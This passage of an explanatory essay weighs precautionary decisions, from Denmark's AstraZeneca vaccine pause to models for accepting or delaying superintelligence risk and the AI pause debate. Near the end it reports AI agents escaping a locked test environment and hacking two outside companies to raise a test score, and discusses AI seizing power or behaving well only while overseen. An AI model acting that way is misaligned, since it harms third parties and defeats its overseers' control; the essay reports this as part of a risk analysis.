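The length of the delay mattered more. If the alternative had been 16 weeks away, the delay would have led to about eight intensive-care admissions among people aged 65 to 69, more than even the Danish estimate of five clots.

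Infection was not especially rare in Denmark, which was recording about 75 cases per 100,000 people a week, or roughly 325 a month. The EMA's analysis of the vaccine at different infection rates counted 55 a month as low and 401 as medium. Denmark's extensive testing raised its count, but stopping the vaccine would do little harm mainly because most of the people still waiting were at lower risk. Denmark had already invited most of those in greatest danger, and in the previous four weeks it had registered only one COVID-19 death among people under 60.

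Søren Brostrøm, the head of the Danish Health Authority, agreed with the EMA that the benefits of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine outweighed its risks in general. In the authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, he said he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine" if Denmark were in a violent third outbreak, with hospitals under pressure and a less advanced vaccination programme.

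The authority still found against the vaccine when it assumed a disease burden two or three times as high. On its figures for people aged 65 to 69, the two sides would balance only if the burden were about five times as high or the delay lasted about ten weeks.

### Who pays for a false alarm, and who for a missed danger

In March, before anyone knew whether the vaccine caused the clots, an authority could make two kinds of mistake. It could stop using a harmless vaccine (a false alarm), or keep using one harmful enough that stopping would have been better (a missed danger).

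Let r be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − r) × F and carrying on has one of r × M, so the break-even probability is F / (F + M). As with the orchardist and the road authority, it depends on who is choosing. Here are three made-up examples:

| Who is choosing | False alarm (F) | Missed danger (M) | Stop if r is above |
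|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy 25-year-old who can get another vaccine next week | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| A regulator whose country would have to wait for other vaccines | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| The company that makes the vaccine | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Suppose all three put the probability at 20%. The 25-year-old should wait for the other vaccine, since a false alarm would mean only a wasted week. The regulator should carry on, because its false alarm would leave many people unprotected, including some much older than 25. The company should want to carry on too, since a false alarm would lose it sales and perhaps its reputation. If new cases raised the probability to 40%, the regulator should stop, but the company still would not want to.

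Each of them is reasonable given the costs they face, but that doesn't make all three choices equally good for everyone else. The company's M includes compensation and lost business, but it includes the suffering of people with clots only to the extent that the law or the company's own conscience makes the company count it. If governments promised to pay the compensation, the company's threshold would rise even though the vaccine was no safer. This is one reason to have a regulator whose costs are meant to include other people's.

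But adding up everyone's harms and benefits can hide who bears the harms. Denmark offered vaccines to everybody aged 16 and over, so most of the people it vaccinated were in little danger from COVID-19. A young adult who took the AstraZeneca vaccine accepted a small risk of a clot partly to protect older people and help the country reopen. The vaccine could do more good than harm overall even if its risks outweighed its benefits for that young adult.

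The Danish Health Authority noted that a mass programme urges healthy people to accept a vaccine without a doctor weighing up their particular case, so they depend heavily on the authorities' judgement. In its April advice, the British committee, the JCVI, said that people could make an informed choice to have the AstraZeneca vaccine if they wanted protection sooner.

Caution can also do more harm to people who are hard to reach. The AstraZeneca vaccine was easier to store and transport than the others, and the JCVI recognised that it might be the only practical one in some settings. The JCVI advised using it there because the realistic alternative was no vaccine.

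### Were the authorities avoiding blame?

A less flattering explanation is that the authorities differed in how much they feared criticism. Doctors can often identify a person who develops a clot after vaccination, and journalists can ask who approved the vaccine, but nobody can identify the person who caught COVID-19 because of a two-week delay. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore give full weight to the clots but almost none to the infections.

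The suspensions in March fit this explanation fairly well. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. If countries had paused because delay would do them little harm, we would expect them to have had fewer infections. In January they had more, about 350 new cases per million people a day compared with 214, although the difference could be due to chance and the figures might have changed by March. Most governments resumed within hours of the EMA's statement, too soon for infections or supplies to have changed much. It looks as if they were relying on a respected agency to shield them from blame, but they may instead have learned something from its review.

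Fear of blame explains less about the decisions made in April and May. The British age limit moved to about the point where the estimated harms overtook the benefits, and Denmark's conclusion still holds using the EMA's clot figure. Brostrøm also announced the conditions for using the vaccine again, which an official worried only about clots would have had little reason to do.

Public trust is harder to separate from the harms being weighed, because losing it could slow vaccination. The Danish authority openly took trust into account. If half the people offered the AstraZeneca vaccine waited for a different one, reintroducing AstraZeneca's could delay the protection of older people by much more than a week.

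Later studies mostly suggest that the March suspensions did little lasting damage to vaccination overall. Jain and Lorgelly compared changes in uptake between countries that paused and countries that didn't, allowing for differences in vaccine supply. They estimated that pausing lowered uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine by 0.52% and of both doses by 1.49%. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, nor was the effect on uptake of the AstraZeneca vaccine itself. But most of these pauses lasted about a week, and people in countries that didn't pause saw the same news, which may have hidden some of the effect. The comparison also leaves out Denmark, Norway and the UK.

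Willingness to be vaccinated may have dipped sharply but briefly. Albanese and colleagues surveyed 696 people in and around Luxembourg and compared answers given just before and just after the EMA's statement on 18 March. They estimated that the share willing to have a vaccine jumped from about 34% to 83%. Only 132 answers were close enough to the statement to be used in that estimate, and the true jump could plausibly have been anywhere from 14 to 93 percentage points.

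In Denmark, a survey of almost 1,500 people found 89% willing to be vaccinated in February and the same share in late March, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness despite Oxford-AstraZeneca pause*. But the respondents rated the AstraZeneca vaccine as less safe than Pfizer's. In Italy too, the suspension shifted people towards Pfizer, according to research cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. The Danish authority worried that people would refuse this one vaccine, which they could do while still being willing to take another. If people will wait for a different brand, offering the AstraZeneca vaccine again saves less time than the number of available doses would suggest.

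## What if they value the gains and losses differently?

In the vaccine decisions, most people could accept that a clot was about as bad as a stay in intensive care. People who argue about AI often have no common measure like that. Suppose Mira and Jonas agree about every probability and every consequence, and disagree only about how good or bad the consequences would be.

They are deciding whether a new technology should go ahead. Holding back keeps life as it is, which has a value of S. Going ahead brings disaster (D) with probability p, and success (G) otherwise. Going ahead has the higher expected utility if

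(1 − p) × G + p × D > S,

which makes the break-even probability

(G − S) / (G − D).

The top of the fraction is how much better success would be than life as it is, and the bottom is how much better success would be than disaster.

| | Life as it is (S) | Success (G) | Disaster (D) | Break-even | At a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 95 | 100 | 0 | 5% | Hold back |
| Jonas | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40% | Go ahead |
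| Jonas, later | 60 | 100 | −900 | 4% | Hold back |

Mira thinks life is already nearly as good as the technology could make it, while Jonas thinks success would be a great improvement. Jonas later realises that the disaster would destroy something he had not been counting. He still thinks success would be a great improvement, but he now agrees with Mira about what to do, even though neither of them has changed their probability estimates.

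People rarely state their break-even probability, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did in a 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. A 10% risk is five times that limit, but the limit counts only the gain in knowledge. Someone with the same Faust parameter might accept more risk if the benefits also included a cure for cancer.

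### Longer lives against a risk of death

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, considers a much larger gain in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Without it, about 170,000 people die every day. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to operating on a heart patient who may die during the operation but will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

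His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everybody would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

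(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit falls quickly if the gain is smaller. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, it would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom's general formula for the limit is

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400 in the main example). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life after the launch lasted 60 years and each year was twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

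A 10% risk easily passes all these tests. Someone who cares only about expected years should accept it for any gain of more than about four and a half years, since 0.9 × 44.5 is just over 40.

But the formula sets the value of disaster at zero, as if the worst AI could do were to kill people painlessly. Several readers of the paper objected online that misused or badly designed AI might keep people alive in misery. If disaster is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit drops from 97% to 49%.

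### How long to wait

A choice between launching now and never launching is unusual, so Bostrom then asks when the best time to launch is. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting therefore makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

Call the risk of launching today p₀, and let g be the fraction by which it falls each year. The formula uses the equivalent continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is

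(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a life expectancy of 40 years before the launch and 1,400 after it, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
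| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

A rough calculation is enough to check the top row. Waiting a year gives each person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If research cuts a 10% risk by a tenth in that year, the risk falls by only one percentage point, so the wait isn't worth it. The risk would have to fall by about 20% a year to justify any delay. The best delay never exceeds about 19 months at any rate of progress.

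In most rows, the longest delay comes at a moderate rate of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and the work is soon done when it is very fast.

Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which Bostrom sets at 3% a year for his middle value. Discounting reduces the value of a very long life much more than it reduces the harm of dying soon, so it usually favours waiting. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, someone who discounts the future wants that better life soon, and launching at once is best again. At a 10% risk, 3% discounting makes little difference, and the best delay stays below two years.

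Two people who agree about superintelligence in every respect may still want different launch dates because of their ages. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then implies that someone with eight years left should want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait, so anybody who gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date. He also considers the view that about 70 years is a full life and that further years add little. That view would favour longer delays, since young people would be risking the years that matter most to gain years of little value. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks old age seems worth little mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

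More detailed versions of the model let the rate of progress vary. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for some months or a few years. All of this depends on whether slowing down would make AI safer in practice, which is a question of fact rather than of values.

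Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly run pause could make things worse. Most importantly, he counts only the interests of people who already exist.

### People who might never be born

Philosophers call this restriction a person-affecting view. *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, 2009) gives its slogan, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so on this view the absence of those lives is bad for no one. The impersonal view counts their lives as well.

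Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a donor with $4,500, which could save one child from malaria. The same money, given to a group that works against nuclear war, would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If humanity survives, the donor expects 10¹⁷ good lives to follow. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of ten future lives, so the impersonal view favours giving to the group over saving the child, even though that gift will almost certainly achieve nothing.

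Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, and person-affecting views mostly avoid it. But these views have trouble with ordinary cases. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines a woman called Clare who is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease and live to 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think Clare should wait. Yet conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would probably be well worth living. A person-affecting view needs some amendment to explain why conceiving now would be wrong. The amendment doesn't have to say that creating more people is good, since Clare has one child either way.

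Bostrom's simple model shows how much this dispute matters. Let V be the total years future people will live if humanity survives, divided by the number of people alive today. Suppose V is the same with or without superintelligence, and someone values those years as much as their own. The highest acceptable risk is then 1,360 / (1,400 + V).

| Future years counted for each person alive today (V) | Highest acceptable risk |
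|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 12,200 | 10% |
| 1 billion | About 1 in 700,000 |

The last row roughly matches Thornley's 10¹⁷ lives if each lasts 80 years. The limit reaches 10% much earlier, at about 150 future lives for each person now alive, so someone who puts the risk at 10% can oppose an immediate launch without believing in an astronomically large future.

The table assumes that humanity is safe if it doesn't launch superintelligence, but it may not be. If there is a 15% chance that nuclear war or an engineered disease will wipe everyone out, and superintelligence would prevent this, then on the impersonal view launching at a 10% risk is better than never launching. Waiting a few decades to launch could be better still, because that is a tiny part of a very long future. In earlier work from 2003, Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be right on the impersonal view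 if they make extinction less likely.

People can also hold a position in between. One online reader asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about themselves should launch at once and can expect 1,260 more years. If they accept 1,134 years instead, they can wait about six and a half years, which halves the risk to 5%.

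Haggstrom, a mathematician who credits Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, objects strongly in *Full speed ahead!* to leaving future generations out. He worries that politicians will take Bostrom's paper as a guide. He also complains that it measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may be right, but he offers no survey to support this, and people's answers might change if they were old or seriously ill.

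Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents', and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Haggstrom points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. In reply to similar criticism online, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more complex view and so worth exploring separately.

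Haggstrom's other objection is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would stand even if Bostrom had measured everyone's interests perfectly, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. Two people could therefore accept the same risk, values and calculation and still disagree about whether a company may go ahead.

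Another reader pointed to one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would think the certain killing monstrous, although it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the model was only meant to show what happens to life expectancy, not what is acceptable.

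### How much is wealth worth?

People hope to get more from AI than longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with wealth. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People can stop using the AI whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Jones made up the 1% figure to illustrate the trade-off.

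They should carry on as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly six. As they get richer, they have more to lose and another 10% matters less to them, so the ratio rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which economists often write as γ. In this model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

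| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is five. The average American values a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, so they should stop at once, whichever of these values of γ they have. But someone who consumes half the average and has a γ of 2 values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. That is less than five, so they should want to carry on.

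When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. On Jones's figures, unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's if γ is 2, and a twelfth better if γ is 3. If γ is 2, people should accept a single gamble with up to about a 14% chance of killing everyone in return for getting that wealth immediately. If γ is 3, the limit is about 8%, so a 10% risk would be acceptable in the first case but too high in the second.

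Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Jones finds that people can reasonably accept large risks of extinction, even with a high γ, if AI would also greatly reduce deaths from other causes. This explains much of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones. Someone who expects AI mainly to make goods cheaper should accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

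Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower limits than Jones. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of up to 40% in an economy run by AI, and calculate the risk of immediate extinction that would make the two equally good. The table gives their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column applies their formulas to a different assumption about how well off people already are.

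| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people consume 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is hard to believe. Everyone would already be so close to the best possible life that even enormous wealth would add almost nothing. If the multiple is 50 instead, a 10% risk is still too high, but barely, for someone with a risk aversion of 1.5, the value the two economists prefer. Their broader finding still holds, because a modest change in risk aversion affects the answer more than most disagreements about AI could.

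### Paying to make the gamble safer

Besides launching a dangerous technology or giving it up, people can spend money on making it safer, and those with different values disagree less about that option. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of national income a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even for someone who gives future generations no weight.

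For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Growiec and Prettner's figures are far higher. Even with a risk aversion of 1, they find that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because they assume consumption grows by 30% a year, so the eighth that people kept would match today's consumption within about seven years. The result is of little use for judging what people should give up before such growth begins.

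Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should base their spending on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes. They think basing it on the vast number of future people would go too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not impose. Mira might oppose a launch for the sake of future generations and Jonas might support it for the sake of his own health, but both could vote for a safety budget of 1% of national income if they expected the money to do some good.

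### Disliking risk itself

In expected-utility theory, people are averse to risk only because extra money or extra years are worth less to them than the ones they already have. Once Mira and Jonas have put a utility on every outcome, those utilities already reflect their aversion to risk, and they should just average them, weighted by probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees, arguing in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people can also reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities, even if they agree on every utility and probability.

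Suppose a gamble pays 100 units of utility with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 85. The expected utility of the gamble is 90, so Jonas accepts it. On Buchak's theory, Mira can start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability:

value = worst + w(p) × (best − worst).

If Mira's weight w(p) is the square of p, the probability of the better outcome, then w(0.9) is 0.81. The gamble is worth only 81 to her, so she takes the sure 85.

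Mira would give the same odds as Jonas on any bet about what will happen, but she is less inclined than he is to think that a good chance of gaining something makes up for a small chance of losing everything. She doesn't think she is unlucky, and she doesn't distrust the 90%, which would be ambiguity aversion.

Her weights reduce the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simple model from 97% to 83% if success brings 1,400 years, and from 33% to 18% if it brings 60. These calculations treat the 40, 60 and 1,400 years as certain, and every year as equally valuable. At a 10% risk, Jonas needs success to add about four and a half years to his life, while Mira needs it to add nearly nine and a half. If it would add seven, Jonas should accept the risk and Mira should not, although they agree about everything except how to treat risk.

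Buchak's theory can also explain two preferences that many people have about Allais's lottery tickets, which no set of utilities could explain together. If the weight is the probability raised to the power of 1.3 and every dollar is equally valuable, the sure $2,400 beats the draw that might pay nothing, which is worth about $2,393. When most tickets pay nothing in either draw, a 33% chance of $2,500 beats a 34% chance of $2,400, because the first is worth about $592 and the second about $590.

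A serious objection is that people who follow the theory can change their minds for no apparent reason. Suppose someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, Mira gets 100 whatever she does. If it lands tails, she gets her choice of the sure 85 or the gamble. Before the toss, choosing the gamble gives her a 95% chance of 100 overall, which is worth 90.25 to her. Choosing the 85 is worth 88.75, so she plans to gamble. If the coin then lands tails, she faces the original choice and prefers the 85. Yet she knew all along that the coin might land tails, and she has learned nothing new about the gamble.

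Somebody could profit from this, because Mira would pay 1 unit before the toss to commit herself to the gamble and, after tails, another 3 to get out of it. She would end up with 81, when she could have had 85 by planning from the start to take the 85. An expected-utility maximiser would prefer the gamble both before and after the toss, so would not pay to get out of it.

Defenders of the theory reply that Mira can anticipate this. If she knows she will want to get out after tails, and somebody will let her, she won't pay to commit herself. They also deny that she has changed her mind for no reason. Before the toss, the gamble adds only a 5% chance of ending up with nothing, and after tails the chance is 10%. Someone who cares about the whole spread of possible outcomes can reasonably treat these as different choices.

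The reply shows that Mira need not lose money to a swindler. Her position is still awkward, because she would pay for the commitment if it were binding, to stop herself from making a choice that she can already predict and will think is right when she makes it.

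## Would slowing AI down lower the risk?

Mira and Jonas first disagreed because Mira expected a precaution to cut a 10% risk to 4%, while Jonas expected it to cut the risk only to 9%. People who fear AI disagree in the same way about slowing its development. Some expect a slowdown to remove most of the danger, while others think it would make a disaster more likely.

### The 2023 pause debate

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. It took place on the EA Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

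Earlier that year, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. The organisers of the debate could not find anyone to defend that request. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway. The participants argued about these options instead:

| Proposal | What would happen | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
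| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before less careful rivals catch up |
| Regulatory pause | Governments hold back the most advanced models | When an agency is ready to check them |
| Total stop | Governments ban more advanced AI everywhere | Perhaps after a few decades, when enforcement fails |
| No pause | Development carries on at its current rate | |

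One person can support the first of these and oppose the third. David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, said afterwards that many opponents had been against something supporters weren't suggesting. Asking how far "a pause" would lower the risk, without saying which kind, is therefore as vague as asking for p(doom) without giving a date.

### How a pause could help or backfire

The main argument for a pause is that it gives safety researchers time to catch up. Suppose the risk starts at 10%, and safety research continues during a two-year pause while AI gets no more capable. If research halves the risk every two years, the risk falls to 5% by the end of the pause. If halving the risk takes ten years, it falls only to 8.7%.

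The value of the time also depends on when the pause comes. Researchers learn more from experiments on advanced models, so they should get more out of a pause that starts shortly before AI becomes dangerous. But people might not recognise that moment. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought that safety research done before there were interesting systems to study had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early work had been right.

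A pause in training would not stop computer chips from improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers could buy four times as much with the same money after a four-year pause. This unused computing power, known as a compute overhang, would make AI improve in one jump when the pause ended, and developers would miss the chance to find and fix problems in intermediate models. Governments could limit the jump by lifting the pause gradually, but Belrose thought they would be under pressure to lift it quickly once other countries started to catch up.

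A pause could also shift progress to less careful developers. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so they would lose ground to companies that ignore it. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join labs in countries without a pause, and illegal labs to use computers there remotely.

A made-up example shows how much of this a pause could withstand. Suppose that without a pause a careful developer is sure to build advanced AI first, with a 10% risk of disaster. A pause would cut that risk to 4%, but it might let a careless developer get there first, with a 25% risk. If the chance of that is one in ten, the overall risk is

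0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25% = 6.1%,

and the pause has helped. If the chance is more than about 29%, the pause has made things worse.

A developer that knew the size of its lead could avoid this problem. If the nearest careless rival were two years behind, the developer could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish first. In practice, the developer would have to guess its lead, and supporters of a surgical pause advise guessing low.

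The last mechanism is enforcement. Governments would probably monitor powerful chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join. But chips keep getting cheaper and training methods more efficient, so governments would have to control smaller and smaller computers. Belrose thought a successful treaty would require some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett pointed out that some supposedly temporary bans had become permanent. He feared that a pause would drag on until it either collapsed, releasing the overhang all at once, or needed increasingly harsh international pressure to keep it going. Manheim answered that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none had yet led to global tyranny.

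Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by not getting signed or not working. He did worry about a permanent ban, because he thought a world that never got AI had a better than 50% chance of catastrophe or serious decline within a century. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. The two figures cover different outcomes, so they can't be compared directly, but they explain how he could favour short, carefully designed pauses and be uneasy about a permanent ban.

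Manheim became convinced that the participants differed mostly in their predictions rather than their values, which fits what Koçak and colleagues later found in podcast transcripts. This encouraged him because he expected accumulating evidence to eventually bring the two sides together.

### Nearly the same risk, opposite verdicts

In a 2025 online discussion, one person with a p(doom) of about 10% said that whether they would accept a slowdown depended on how much it lowered that number. Two others had similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years but disagreed about a pause.

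The opponent of a pause put the chance of extinction at about 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. In their view, safety research depends on people developing AI and using it in the real world, so a pause would interrupt the research it was meant to help.

The supporter put the chance of extinction at about 6% by multiplying an 85% chance that somebody builds AI powerful enough to transform the world, a 30% chance that it then seizes power, and a 25% chance that everyone dies as a result. The supporter wanted a two-year pause at about the point when AI could do all the safety research itself. Without a pause, people might have only a few months for that research before AI became far more capable than they were, and perhaps 7% of developers' effort would go into safety. A pause might increase the time to two years and the share of effort to 70%, each roughly a tenfold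 increase, allowing about a hundred times as much safety work. The supporter guessed that this would cut the risk of AI seizing power by a third or a half.

The supporter also estimated how much a delay would harm people alive today. Suppose each year of delay is as bad as 0.5% of people dying, and AI seizing power is as bad as 60% of them dying. If AI has a 30% chance of seizing power, the expected loss is 18%. A two-year pause that cut the risk by a third would reduce that loss by 6 percentage points, while the delay would add 1 point. The pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than an eighteenth.

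If we assume the same harm from delay, use the opponent's figures and count only extinction, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk from 4% to 3.5% to be worthwhile, which is a fairly small improvement. So the opponent must expect a pause to reduce the risk very little, or think delay is much more harmful than the supporter does. Both seem to be true. The opponent wanted everyone alive today to have the chance of a longer and more interesting life, and feared the powers governments would need to enforce a pause.

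They also disagreed about whether a pause would concentrate power or spread it out. The supporter thought that if AI improved very quickly, a tiny group could gain control of it before anyone else had time to react. A slowdown would give everyone else that time, which the supporter thought mattered more than the extra power governments would need.

Another participant in the discussion thought superintelligent AI was impossible to control, and wanted a permanent halt but didn't expect one. This person still supported delay, much as a patient with incurable cancer might want treatment to gain a few good years. On this view, a slowdown can be worth its drawbacks even if the eventual risk stays the same.

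### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began calling for the option to slow down. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main concern was that AI might soon automate AI research, making progress too fast for people to understand or control the results.

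Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further in September. He had previously not seen the point of a pause, despite his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that the question in 2023 was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

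Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

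Amodei now thinks that researchers could learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, a 10% risk has to fall by about 20% a year to justify any delay, so a reduction as large as the one Amodei describes would more than justify one.

The incident with OpenAI's agents counts against Belrose's 2023 argument for continuing AI development, which took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that safety research was going fairly well. Others had replied that a model might behave well only while people had power over it. The incident does not settle whether models secretly have other goals, but it shows that training the agents to be polite had not made them safe. It also supports Belrose's view that researchers need advanced systems to study, since a less capable model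 could not have failed in this way.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on how societies govern them. His own 10–25% estimate must therefore be partly a prediction about what people will do. If people could lower the risk to 2%, someone who refuses a 10% risk might be willing to go ahead.

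This is a good objection to asking only whether AI is worth a 10% risk, but it leaves open which choices would lower the risk, and by how much. Opponents of AI can accept the whole objection, because someone who wants a ban also thinks the risk depends on what people choose to do.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei also proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

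Amodei still opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. None of these reasons is that a halt would hurt safety research. If today's models can teach researchers as much as he says, researchers could keep studying those models while nobody trained more powerful ones. His case against a halt therefore depends mainly on what rivals would do and what people would lose from the delay. He also runs a company that sells AI, which gives him a financial reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt, though it would also give him a reason to oppose a slowdown.

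### How productive would the research have to be?

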